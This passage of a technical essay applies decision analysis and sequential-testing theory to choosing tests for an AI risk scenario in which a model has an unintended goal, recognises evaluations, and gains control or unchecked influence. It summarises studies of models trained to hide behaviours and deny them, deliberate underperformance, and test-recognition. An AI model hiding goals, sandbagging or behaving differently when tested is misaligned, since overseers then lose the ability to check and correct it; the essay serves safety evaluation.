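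To measure a test's sensitivity, researchers need models known to have the problem, and they usually have to build them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With the best tool, one of the guesses was right in 58.0% of runs, but the rate varied with how the model had learned its behaviour. For models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, it was 87% or 83%, depending on how they had been trained not to confess. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% for models that had learned from example conversations. At a threshold of 0.15, a test of A with a false-positive rate of 0.1 would be worth about 7 if its sensitivity were 85%, and 1.8 if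 it were 31%. It isn't clear which group a model with a naturally acquired goal would resemble, if either.

There is some evidence that models built for testing are too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the originals. An AI investigator that saw the differences identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the best investigator without them. The traces largely came from training on a single narrow subject. They faded when the researchers mixed in unrelated text, and ordinary chat training left few or none. A sensitivity of 91% on such models may therefore be a poor guide to the sensitivity for a goal that emerged during broad training.

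Bismut and Straub illustrate this kind of mismatch with a hypothetical inspection. Without inspecting, the engineer expects a loss of 0.94. An engineer who learned the error rates from specimens with mostly large defects would expect inspection to cut the loss to 0.63. But most defects in the real structure are small, so relying on those error rates cuts the expected loss only to 0.81. The engineer thinks the inspection is worth 0.31 when it is worth 0.13.

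Measuring a false-positive rate requires models that researchers know to be clean, and there is less data on these. All 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates measure only sensitivity. An investigator required to make ten guesses would presumably make ten about a clean model too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial round in which a team had 40 hours of work to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team suspected none of the three honest models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a test with a false-positive rate of 0.3 would clear all three about one time in three. Real models may well also have odd habits that could mislead a team, and these honest models had none.

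Tests often measure a proxy that is easier to observe than the prerequisite itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that a benchmark score may mix several abilities together. The questions about transcripts are a proxy for B. One flaw is that the answers depend partly on which model wrote the transcript, which accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like real-use transcripts seemed. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. If a benchmark takes its real-use examples from that model, a judge may seem to recognise tests when it is partly recognising a writing style, which is a false positive. Real-use examples from other models can hide a real ability and cause a miss. Li and colleagues propose a correction, and advise drawing the examples from the same family as the model under test where possible. Their questions also measure only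 whether a model can spot a test when asked. A model might do that reliably but never consider whether it is being tested while it works, so a high score can overstate the danger.

### What "not found" is worth, and for how long

Odds make it easier to compare the two possible results. A positive result multiplies the odds that the prerequisite holds by s / f, and a negative result multiplies them by (1 − s) / (1 − f). For the weak test of A these factors are 2 and 0.57. The two results move the odds equally far in opposite directions only if the test's miss rate, 1 − s, equals its false-alarm rate, f, which is true of few tests.

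Success on a capability test is usually stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can, unless it cheated or had seen the answer, so false positives are rare. Failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. If the team gives a capability a probability of 0.5, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, finding the capability raises the probability to 0.97, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 0.29. A broad screen for suspicious behaviour might instead have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. Starting again from 0.5, a positive result raises the probability to 0.70 and a negative one lowers it to 0.08, so the screen is better at ruling out the behaviour than at confirming it. The company's choice between the two kinds of test depends on which result could change its decision.

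A negative result also applies only to the model the team tested, with the prompts and tools available at the time. Jackson and colleagues list rapid growth in capabilities as one reason estimates of AI risk can shift suddenly. Models' ability to recognise tests also seems to be growing. Among the 12 models that Li and colleagues compared, the newest from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but its lowest score came from a smaller type of model, so the rise is not due only to the passage of time. A new model rarely loses a capability that its predecessor had, so a positive result usually stays true for longer than a negative one.

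To set an expiry date for a negative result, the team must also estimate the chance that an update brings about the prerequisite. Bismut and Straub use an equivalent estimate for steel bars in concrete. In one of their examples, a sound bar has a 5% chance of starting to corrode between two inspections, and a corroded bar never recovers without repair. Suppose that each update likewise has a 5% chance of giving a model an unintended goal if it has none, and never removes one. If a perfect test finds no such goal today, the probability of A after n updates is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and P(T) is 0.63 times that. P(T) is therefore 0.032 after one update and 0.061 after two, so for a company with a threshold of 0.06, the result expires with the second update.

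A test is worth less when its result expires. Suppose the company plans four releases, today's model and three updates. The safeguard costs 6 per release, the scenario would cost 100 in any release where it occurred, and no other evidence about A arrives between releases. Without a test, the company buys the safeguard every time. A negative result, which has a probability of 0.8, saves the full 6 on the first release. On the second it saves 6 − 3.15 = 2.85, because going without the safeguard now carries an expected loss of 3.15. From the third release the expected loss exceeds 6, so the company buys the safeguard again. The test is therefore worth 0.8 × (6 + 2.85) = 7.1. If the team treated the negative result as permanent, it would value the test at 0.8 × 24 = 19.2. If the company acted on that belief and went without the safeguard for all four releases, the test would be worth only 4.6.

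A new test becomes worthwhile around the expiry date. Just before the third release, a perfect test of A is worth 5.4 for that release alone, up from 4.8 at the start, because a reassuring result has become more likely.

Results about capabilities may go out of date sooner. Suppose the team finds that today's model cannot tell tests from real use, but each update has a 50% chance of giving it that ability. After a single update, P(T) is back at 0.07, and the company with a threshold of 0.06 needs the safeguard again.

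### Running a weak test or building a better one

Many tests produce a score, and changing the cut-off for a positive result can make a test more valuable at almost no cost. Bismut and Straub work through an electrical test for corrosion, where repairs cost €5 million and unrepaired corrosion costs €50 million. An earlier study had recommended a cut-off that gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.29, which makes the test worth about €0.6 million. Corrosion has a probability of only 0.05 in this example, so false alarms are the larger expense. A stricter cut-off lowers the sensitivity to about 0.71 and the false-positive rate to about 0.10, and raises the test's value to €1.1 million. A safety team that sets its cut-off by habit, or to reach a respectable detection rate, may be wasting much of the value of a test it already has.

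Other improvements take research. The AI investigator in *AuditBench* found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which has another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. At a threshold of 0.15, each extra percentage point of sensitivity in a test of A adds 0.096 to the value of testing one model, so a 22.5-point gain would add about 2.2. That benefit would disappear if the new tool also raised the false-positive rate by 18 percentage points. Adding tools doesn't always help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that one method of altering a model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools that revealed useful evidence on their own made no difference once the investigator had to decide when to use them and interpret their output.

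Suppose the team can run its weak test of A now for 2, or first spend 4 developing a better test that also costs 2 to run and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.15, the better test is worth 7.44 before costs and 1.44 after them, while the weak test is worth 2.16 before costs and 0.16 after. Developing the better test is worthwhile for this one decision as long as development costs less than 7.44 − 2.16 = 5.28.

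That assumes the project succeeds before the release date. If it might not, and the team would then use the weak test, spending 4 on development is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is above 76%. If the chance is lower and the team has only one release to decide about, it should not build the better test. Testing C would still come first, with a net value of 1.0.

Building the better test looks much better when several releases are ahead, because the team has to develop it only once. Suppose the company will release four new models and the team holds the same beliefs about each. Running the weak test on all four gives a total net value of 0.64. If the better test is ready only for the last three, and the team runs the weak test on the first, the total is 0.16 + 3 × 5.44 − 4 = 12.5. Running the perfect test of C on all four gives 4.0.

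Repeating the weak test is a poor substitute for improving it. Suppose the company ran it twice and bought the safeguard only after two positive results. Even if the errors in the two runs were independent, the value at a threshold of 0.15 would rise only from 2.16 to 2.38, while the cost would double. A model that recognised the test the first time would probably recognise it again, so the real gain would be smaller.

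## Putting several tests in order

A team with several tests to run may not need all the results. If it finds that the model cannot tell tests from real use, the scenario cannot happen, even if every other prerequisite holds. The team can stop as soon as its results settle the question, so the order of the tests affects how much it spends.

Suppose the team has to find out whether T is true, every test is perfect, and the prerequisites are independent. Testing A costs 2, testing B costs 0.1, and testing whether at least one of the two routes, C or D, is open costs 1. The team can treat "C or D" as a single prerequisite with probability 0.7, so the scenario is a conjunction of three prerequisites. Running all three tests would cost 3.1.

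If the team tests A first, it always incurs A's cost of 2. It tests B only if A holds, and looks for an open route only if both hold, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 1 = 2.20. If the team tests B first, the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.18 × 1 = 2.08. So the team should test B first, although A is the better choice for a team that can run only one test and ignores cost.

### The rule for a conjunction

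To find the cheapest order without trying them all, take any order and swap two neighbouring tests, i and j. Write c for the cost of a test and p for the probability that its prerequisite holds. The swap doesn't affect the tests before the pair. It doesn't affect the tests after it either, because the team reaches those only if i and j both hold, whichever came first. Once the team has reached the pair, testing i first costs c_i + p_i × c_j, and testing j first costs c_j + p_j × c_i. Testing i first is cheaper if

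c_i + p_i × c_j < c_j + p_j × c_i,

which rearranges to

c_i / (1 − p_i) < c_j / (1 − p_j).

Each side is the cost of a test divided by the probability that its prerequisite doesn't hold. Whenever a test with a higher ratio comes directly before one with a lower ratio, swapping them saves money, so the team should run the tests in order from lowest ratio to highest.

| | Cost | Probability of failing to hold | Ratio |
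|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| C or D | 1 | 0.3 | 3.33 |

The ratio is a test's cost divided by the probability that it ends the programme early. B will probably hold, so its test has only a small chance of ending the programme, but the test costs so little that it goes first. If it cost 0.3, its ratio would be 3.0 and A's test would go first.

Running the cheapest tests first would give the order B, C-or-D, A, with an expected cost of 2.26. This is only 9% above the minimum, but the rule can do much worse in other cases. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) shows that, with n tests, running the cheapest first costs at most n times the minimum for any combination of prerequisites, including dependent ones.

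The ratio rule comes from factory inspection, where an inspector rejects an item as soon as it fails one test. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, recounts that Price posed the problem in 1959 and thought an inspector would have to compare every possible order, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten tests. Mitten proved in 1960 that sorting by the ratio is enough. Ünlüyurt (2004), in *Sequential testing of complex systems*, reviewed later work, with applications from manufacturing to telecommunications. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) updates that review and cites a 1972 paper by Butterworth for the rule, but Mitten's proof is older.

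Some evidence suggests that experienced people do not follow the rule unaided. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, asked motorcycle mechanics in what order they would check an engine's parts for a given symptom, how long each check takes, and how likely each part is to be at fault. Exactly one part was faulty, so the best order was by time divided by the probability that the part was at fault, lowest first. This order cut the expected time to a diagnosis by 14% on average compared with the mechanics' orders. For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic's order took 50 minutes and the ratio order took 32. The mechanic would have spent 30 minutes checking a part with a 10.5% chance of being at fault before spending 15 minutes on one with a 52.6% chance.

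These times come from the mechanics' own estimates, and nobody timed any repairs. Kalagnanam and Henrion found that the ratio order remained faster unless the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They could not be sure that the mechanics were trying to save time, since a garage might earn more from a slower diagnosis. One of the two mechanics accepted the new order when Kalagnanam and Henrion explained it, but the other rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine. A safety team might also prefer to test prerequisites in the order in which the scenario would unfold.

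### Alternatives and mixed trees

If any one prerequisite is enough to produce the scenario, the team can stop testing at the first positive result and needs to continue only after a negative one. By the same swap argument, the tests should then run in increasing order of cost divided by the probability that the prerequisite holds.

The team needs this rule when it looks for an open route. Suppose a test of C costs 0.5 and a test of D costs 1. The ratios are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 for C and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for D, so the team tests C first. It tests D only if C is false, so the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, as shown in the table. Testing D first would have an expected cost of 1.3.

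Grieshop describes an earlier use of the same idea in Miller's plan for US Army basic training. Recruits could retake a failed subject several times before they had to leave. Miller treated all the attempts at a subject as one test, and ordered the subjects by the expected cost of those attempts and the chance of failing them all.

Ünlüyurt reports that finishing each group of tests before starting the next is optimal for trees with one or two levels of gates, if the prerequisites are independent and each appears only once. The example has two levels. In deeper trees, this method can cost arbitrarily more than the best plan.

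A small change to the example shows why. Suppose the team splits D into two independent conditions: staff consult the model on decisions that matter (D1, with probability 0.5), and they follow its answers without checking (D2, with probability 0.8). Checking the company's usage logs settles D1 at a cost of 0.1, and testing D2 takes an experiment that costs 1.8. D still has a probability of 0.4 and an expected cost of 1, so a team that finishes each group before moving on still has an expected total cost of 2.08. Checking the logs right after testing B, and using the result to choose the next test, lowers that to 1.89. If D1 is false, C is the only remaining route, so the team tests C next and then A. If D1 is true, the team tests A next and returns to the routes only if A holds.

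In this plan, the next test depends on the last result. A fixed order such as B, C, D1, A, D2 costs 2.03 if the team skips any test that no longer matters. For a pure conjunction, a fixed order is as good as any plan, because the team continues testing only after positive results.

Dependence between prerequisites makes planning even harder. According to Ünlüyurt, nobody then knows an efficient general method for finding the cheapest order, even for a simple conjunction, though one method finds an order that costs at most four times the minimum. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) covers arbitrary trees with dependent prerequisites. It offers an exact search and a faster one that keeps only the most promising partial plans and may miss the best plan. A team with five or six prerequisites can have a computer compare all the plans.

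### Tests that are worthless alone

The ratio rules apply when the team must find out whether T is true. A company that only has to decide about a safeguard can sometimes stop sooner. If the safeguard costs 3 and the team has confirmed A and B, the company should buy it without looking for an open route. The search would cost 1 and have only a 30% chance of saving 3, for an expected saving of 0.9.

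One way to order tests for a decision is to run the one with the highest net value, update the probabilities, and repeat. Computer scientists call this greedy choice. It can fail because some tests are valuable only in combination.

Suppose the threshold is 0.19, so the safeguard costs 19, and no test of A is available. Tests of B and C are each worth nothing alone, because neither can raise the expected loss above 18, which is less than the safeguard costs. But if B and C both hold, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the expected loss is 20 and buying the safeguard saves 1. The two tests together are therefore worth 0.45. A team that considered one test at a time would run neither. At the costs given above, that would not be a mistake, because running both would cost 0.55, more than the pair is worth.

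The same failure becomes expensive when a test of A is available. At the start, A is the only prerequisite whose test has any value alone, so a greedy team tests it first. If A holds, P(T) rises to 0.63 and the company would buy the safeguard. The team then tests B, because the test costs only 0.1 and a negative result would save 19. If B also holds, P(T) rises to 0.7. Ruling out direct control would lower it to 0.4, and ruling out unchecked advice would lower it to 0.5. Both values are above the threshold, so neither test is worth anything alone, and the greedy team stops. Testing both routes together costs only 1 and is worth 5.7, because there is a 30% chance that both are closed and the company could save 19.

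| Plan | Value of the results | Expected cost of testing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B (greedy) | 9.18 | 2.02 | 7.16 |
| A, B, then the routes | 10.21 | 2.20 | 8.01 |
| B, A, then the routes | 10.21 | 2.08 | 8.13 |

Greedy choice would be guaranteed to come close to the best plan if the value of information were always submodular, meaning that each test added less the more the team already knew. This holds for A and B at a threshold of 0.06, where the tests are worth 4.8 and 0.6 separately but only 4.92 together. It fails for B and C at 0.19. Lin and colleagues note that the value of information is generally not submodular, so greedy choice has no general guarantee.

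Engineers face the same problem when they decide what data to collect. *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures* (Di Francesco, Langtry and colleagues, 2023) estimates the value of sensor readings and inspections for a highly stressed part of a railway bridge, and finds that the value of having both differs from the sum of their separate values. A team that adds up the values of individual tests to justify a budget may therefore ask for too much or too little.

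### Looking two steps ahead

A practical remedy is to value every pair of tests as well as every single test. When valuing a pair, the team assumes that it will run the second test only if there is still a reason to after the first result. The team then runs the first test of the best option and repeats the calculation with the new probabilities.

At a threshold of 0.19, testing A alone has a net value of 6.8. Testing A and then B raises this to 7.16, and testing B and then A raises it to 7.28, the highest of any pair, so the team starts with B. If B and then A hold, the calculation shows that the two routes are worth testing as a pair. The team therefore follows the plan worth 8.13, which it would not have found by greedy choice.

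Ten tests have only 45 pairs, so valuing pairs adds little work. But two steps are not always enough. If the model had a third route to the harm, open with probability 0.5, ruling out any two routes would still leave P(T) above 0.19, so the team would have to value all three tests together.

The fault tree shows which combinations to consider. To rule out the scenario, the team must show that A is false, that B is false, or that C and D are both false. To establish it, the team must confirm every member of a minimal cut set, such as {A, B, C}. Each of these sets, and any part of one that remains unsettled after earlier results, can go on the list as if it were a single test. This covers the three-route case without searching every possible triple.

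Greedy choice is still a reasonable fallback for a team without time for a fuller analysis. Kalagnanam and Henrion report that Gorry and Barnett used it for medical diagnosis in 1968 and found that it worked well, although it is not optimal in general. Updating the plan after each result also matters. *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) shows that re-optimising the rest of an inspection plan when results arrive gives an expected cost no higher than keeping to the original plan.

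### Steinhardt's advice on research projects

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, reached a similar rule by thinking about his own work. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) argues against doing the easiest parts of an uncertain project first. If every part must succeed and a hard part turns out to be impossible, the work on the easy parts is wasted. He recommends starting with the parts that give the most information per unit of time, which he measures in two ways.

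One measure is the time a researcher can expect to save by discovering a failure early. Suppose an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first saves four hours if it fails, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard task first saves 30 minutes if it fails, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should come first. The ratio rule gives the same order, since 30 / 0.1 = 300 is less than 240 / 0.6 = 400.

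This method remains practical with more than two tasks, because the swap argument still applies and the researcher only needs to sort the tasks by their ratios. Steinhardt thinks it becomes impractical, on the assumption that the researcher would have to compare every order. Price believed the same about factory inspection.

His other measure is a failure rate, −ln(p) / t, where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes. It assumes that a failure is equally likely to appear at any point in the task, whereas the ratio rule assumes it appears only at the end. The hard task has a rate of 0.229 per hour and the easy one 0.211, so the hard task now comes first. Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice.

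For the safety team, both measures give the order B, A, C-or-D at the original costs. If B's test cost 0.2, the ratio rule would still start with B, but the failure rate would put A first. The ratio rule seems the better guide here, because the programme ends early only on evidence that a prerequisite is absent, and a half-finished search for an unintended goal rarely shows that there is none. In a search for an open route, however, the team might discover on the first day that the model already controls a server cluster. The assumption that results can arrive at any moment fits that case better.

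Steinhardt also advises looking for a low-effort way to find out whether a task is feasible before doing it in full. Someone building a large dataset might first inspect a few thousand examples. Suppose the team has a quick screen for A that costs 0.3. It clears half of the models that have no unintended goal and never clears a model that has one. The screen would end the programme with probability 0.4, so its ratio is 0.75, lower than B's. Running the screen first, followed by B, the full test of A and the search for a route, reduces the expected cost from 2.08 to 1.62.

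The evidence that this approach makes researchers more productive comes from one person's experience. Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, though he adds that other changes also helped.

### When to test in parallel

Testing one prerequisite at a time saves money but takes longer. Suppose the test of A takes eight weeks, the test of B one week and the search for an open route four weeks. The team pays for each test when it starts, and stops waiting once the question is settled. Three plans compare as follows:

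| Plan | Expected cost | Expected weeks | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A, then the routes | 2.08 | 8.9 | 13 |
| A and B together, then the routes | 2.28 | 8.0 | 12 |
| Everything at once | 3.10 | 6.2 | 8 |

The best of these plans depends on the loss from each week of delay. If the loss is below about 0.22 a week, the team should run the tests one by one. Between 0.22 and 0.46, it should run A and B together, and above 0.46 it should start everything at once.

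A fixed release date can matter more than the average. If the company will decide in ten weeks, the one-by-one plan has an 18% chance of not finishing in time, because the team will need all three results whenever A and B both hold. The team can avoid this by starting the tests of A and B immediately and the search for a route by the end of week six, even though the result for A will not have arrived by then.

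Shared overheads are another reason to combine tests. Ünlüyurt describes models in which each batch has a fixed cost, regardless of how many tests it contains. If every round of testing cost the team an extra 0.5, perhaps to book computing time and get approval, the one-by-one plan would cost 3.12 and the plan that starts with A and B together would cost 2.87. Running everything at once would cost 3.60, because the team would often look for a route that no longer mattered.

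All these comparisons assume that a test is wasted once the question is settled. Stopping early saves less if the company will use the result anyway, for another scenario or for its next model. Delaying the study of how staff use the model's advice until the search for unintended goals is finished also saves little if different people do the two tests and those studying staff would otherwise be idle.

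## When the probabilities are themselves in doubt

Every order of testing so far depends on four invented probabilities. A real team would have to estimate its own, and its members might disagree about them. Before spending months testing A, the team should check whether A would still come first if the 0.2 were wrong.

### Where the numbers come from

Jackson and colleagues divide the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgment. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for AI systems, can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident databases often omit which tools the attackers used, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. Experts can estimate any quantity, but their time is expensive, and they struggle to give informed answers without experiments or incidents to start from.

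One way to combine these sources is to have experts turn benchmark results into probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that tried this with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. In the paper's illustration, an expert learns that a model can solve a particular challenge, and raises their estimate of the chance that an attacker using it will succeed in creating malware by 5%. The safety team could treat B the same way, by asking experts how likely a model is to recognise the company's own tests, given its score on a benchmark of how well models tell tests from real use. The answer would still be a judgment, but one informed by a measurement. For A, the team would have to rely almost entirely on judgment.

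*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organisation SaferAI, makes this kind of mapping part of a six-step method:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, and discard the implausible combinations.
2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.
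3. Estimate all of these without AI, from past cases and other records.
4. Choose a benchmark that bears on each estimate.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve progressively harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution for the total harm.

SaferAI developed the method using cyberattacks, and acknowledges in the paper that the third step works differently for scenarios about losing control of an AI system, such as the company's, because they have no version without AI.

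In the fifth step, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The experts discuss their answers as a group, then revise them individually, and they don't have to agree.

The last step begins by fitting a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities, the method uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The fit matters because people tend to report the most plausible value, while P(T) should be calculated from the average. Suppose an expert's best guess for A is 0.2, with a 90% chance that the right figure lies between 0.06 and 0.58. A Beta distribution fits these answers well, but its average is 0.29, because the range stretches much further above the best guess than below it. Using the average instead of the best guess raises P(T) from 0.126 to 0.18.

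A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every input at random from the fitted curves and calculates the risk. In each round it takes all the values from a single expert, so that each expert's opinions stay together. Suppose one expert thinks the company is careless and puts C at 0.8 and D at 0.7, while another thinks it is careful and puts them at 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, as in the example. If the computer mixed the two experts' answers freely, it would find an open route 70% of the time, as before. But the first expert's answers imply a 0.94 probability of an open route and the second's imply 0.28, which average only 0.61. Keeping the experts separate therefore gives a P(T) of 0.11 instead of 0.126. A test of C also removes more variance, 0.0049 instead of 0.0029, because the result helps to show which expert is right about the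 company.

The width of a range doesn't affect the value of testing a prerequisite that either holds or does not, as long as the prerequisites are independent. A team that is firmly at 0.2 for A and a team that wavers evenly between 0.05 and 0.35, which averages 0.2, would calculate the same P(T) and the same value for a perfect test. Width matters in SaferAI's models because each step has a success rate over many attacks, which more data could estimate more precisely. For the company, a wide range means that the average could easily have come out differently.

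### How far to trust the estimates

SaferAI checked its review process by giving a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified. The expert objected to all three. For example, when SaferAI had raised the chance of one step from 50% to 85%, he suggested about 60%. The result is encouraging, but SaferAI had warned him that some values might be false, and had changed them by 20 to 65 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a smaller error, such as 0.2 instead of 0.3.

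The largest trial of the method, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine cyberattack scenarios. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make and then revise 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Ideally, experts would give wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation between the two was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A narrow range may therefore depend more on who gave it than on how certain the answer is.

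To save time, the researchers did not ask how AI would change any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success, because that chance had little room to rise. Skipping such steps makes sense when measuring how much AI adds, but it would be a mistake when choosing tests. B would stay fixed at 0.9, even though the team's chance of a negative result is twice as large if the right figure is 0.8.

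For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. In the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. The simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the experts did, but this may only be because five prompts to one model are less varied than five people.

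A safety team would find the language model's record on probabilities more relevant than its record on quantities, but agreement with nine people does not show that the model's probabilities are accurate. Jackson and colleagues also point to a circularity, since the estimator is the same kind of system as the one whose risk it estimates. This problem is worst for A, where the team would be asking a language model how likely language models are to have unintended goals. Surveys of language models can also be hard to repeat. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) surveyed language models for the inputs to an economic model of misaligned AI, and two sets of answers implied probabilities of about 68% and 83% for a common loss that would reduce people's incomes. The researchers could not verify which versions of the models had answered, or with what settings, so nobody could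 repeat the survey with confidence.

### Finding the bottleneck

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that breaking a scenario into steps reveals bottlenecks, the steps that most limit the whole. It reviews an earlier study by Rodriguez and colleagues, which counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. SaferAI prefers to use probability, which is easier to apply to other kinds of risk. The bottleneck in a chain where every step has to succeed is then the least likely step, which is A in the company's scenario. C and D are not bottlenecks, however unlikely either one is, because each is an alternative to the other.

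The paper recommends spending the most effort on experiments that could most change the uncertainty about the risk, and on reaching agreement about the bottlenecks. To find these priorities, it suggests a form of sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst varies the inputs to see which one's uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimated risk. Alternatively, the analyst can look for the disagreement between experts that most affects the result. The paper expects quantities to rank highest at first because they have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

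The team has so far taken for granted the loss of 100 in the company's calculation. If the scenario would actually cost 300, a safeguard that costs 20 is worth buying at any probability above 0.067, rather than 0.20. The company should then buy it today without any test. A perfect test of A would still be the most valuable, at 16, but B would now be worth 2 and C nothing. Asking the finance department for a better estimate of the loss might therefore help the decision as much as some of the experiments.

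Murray and colleagues also asked which factors account for the increase in risk that AI brings. They used Shapley values, which divide a total among its causes. The calculation switches the factors from their old values to their new ones in every possible order and assigns each factor its average contribution. Because the factors in these models are multiplied together, the researchers worked with logarithms. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made the damage eight times as large, the number of attackers would account for 25% of the increase on the log scale and the damage for 75%. No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, and a factor that mattered most in one could be insignificant in another. A team therefore cannot apply the ranking from one fault tree to another.

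### Whether the ranking survives

The table shows how much variance a perfect test of each prerequisite would remove if the team changed only the probability of A.

| Probability of A | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0635 | 0.0018 | 0.0029 | 0.0019 | A, C, D, B |
| 0.5 | 0.0992 | 0.0110 | 0.0182 | 0.0122 | A, C, D, B |
| 0.95 | 0.0189 | 0.0398 | 0.0658 | 0.0439 | C, D, B, A |

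The order is the same whether A's probability is 0.2 or 0.5, so an error of that size would not affect the ranking. C overtakes A at about 0.845. At 0.95 A is last, because the team is almost sure of it and the other three matter more when an unintended goal is likely. C, D and B always stay in that order, because raising A's probability increases all three in the same proportion.

So two researchers who put A at 0.2 and 0.95 are both right to want different tests. Such gaps are plausible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report as finding that some experts consider a loss of control over AI within several years implausible, while others consider it likely. The researchers would also disagree if they cared only about the decision. At a threshold of 0.20, the first should test A, as before. The second already wants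 the safeguard, so a test is useful only if it could show the safeguard to be unnecessary. A test of B is then worth 2, a test of A is worth 1, and tests of C and D are worth nothing, even though they would remove more uncertainty.

If the two have to share one experiment, there is a good case for testing A. They start with probabilities of 0.126 and 0.60 for the scenario. A perfect test of A would move both to 0.63 if it found an unintended goal and to 0 if it found none. A positive result for C would leave them at 0.18 and 0.86, still far apart.

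To check a ranking, the team can vary every input over its plausible range and record how often each prerequisite comes first. Suppose it tries these values in every combination:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A test of A removes the most variance in 78 of the 81 combinations. In those 78, A's interval contains all the others, so a perfect test of A is also worth at least as much as any other at every threshold. C comes first in the remaining three, which combine the highest value for A with the lowest values for C and D, so that an open route is less likely than an unintended goal.

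Second place is much less certain. Among the other three prerequisites, C comes first in 11 of the 27 combinations, B in 10 and D in 6. The team should start with A and not spend time arguing about C and B, whose order depends on numbers it doesn't know. It can choose between them by cost or wait for better estimates. If it decides that 0.95 is also plausible for A, it should hesitate about A as well, because at that value A comes first in only one of the 27 combinations.

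This count gives every combination the same weight, including some that nobody believes. A larger team could instead calculate the ranking from each member's own numbers, for the same reason that SaferAI draws from one expert at a time. The team should also vary the tests' costs and error rates, since a small change in the weak test's sensitivity moved A ahead of C.

Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, recommend checks of this kind because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. The models therefore can't be compared with past events, as an insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods. If the estimated risk barely changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. If the order of importance, measured for example by Shapley values, stays the same when the estimates come from different people,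 the model is at least coherent, though neither low sensitivity nor a stable order shows that the model is right.

The workshop also favoured building several models of the same risk. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage and still identify the same intervention as the best of three. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. It is useful for choosing a first test, which requires only a ranking. But the agreement is weaker evidence if the teams that built the models consulted the same experts or overlooked the same route, because their results are then not independent.

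### Errors in the tree

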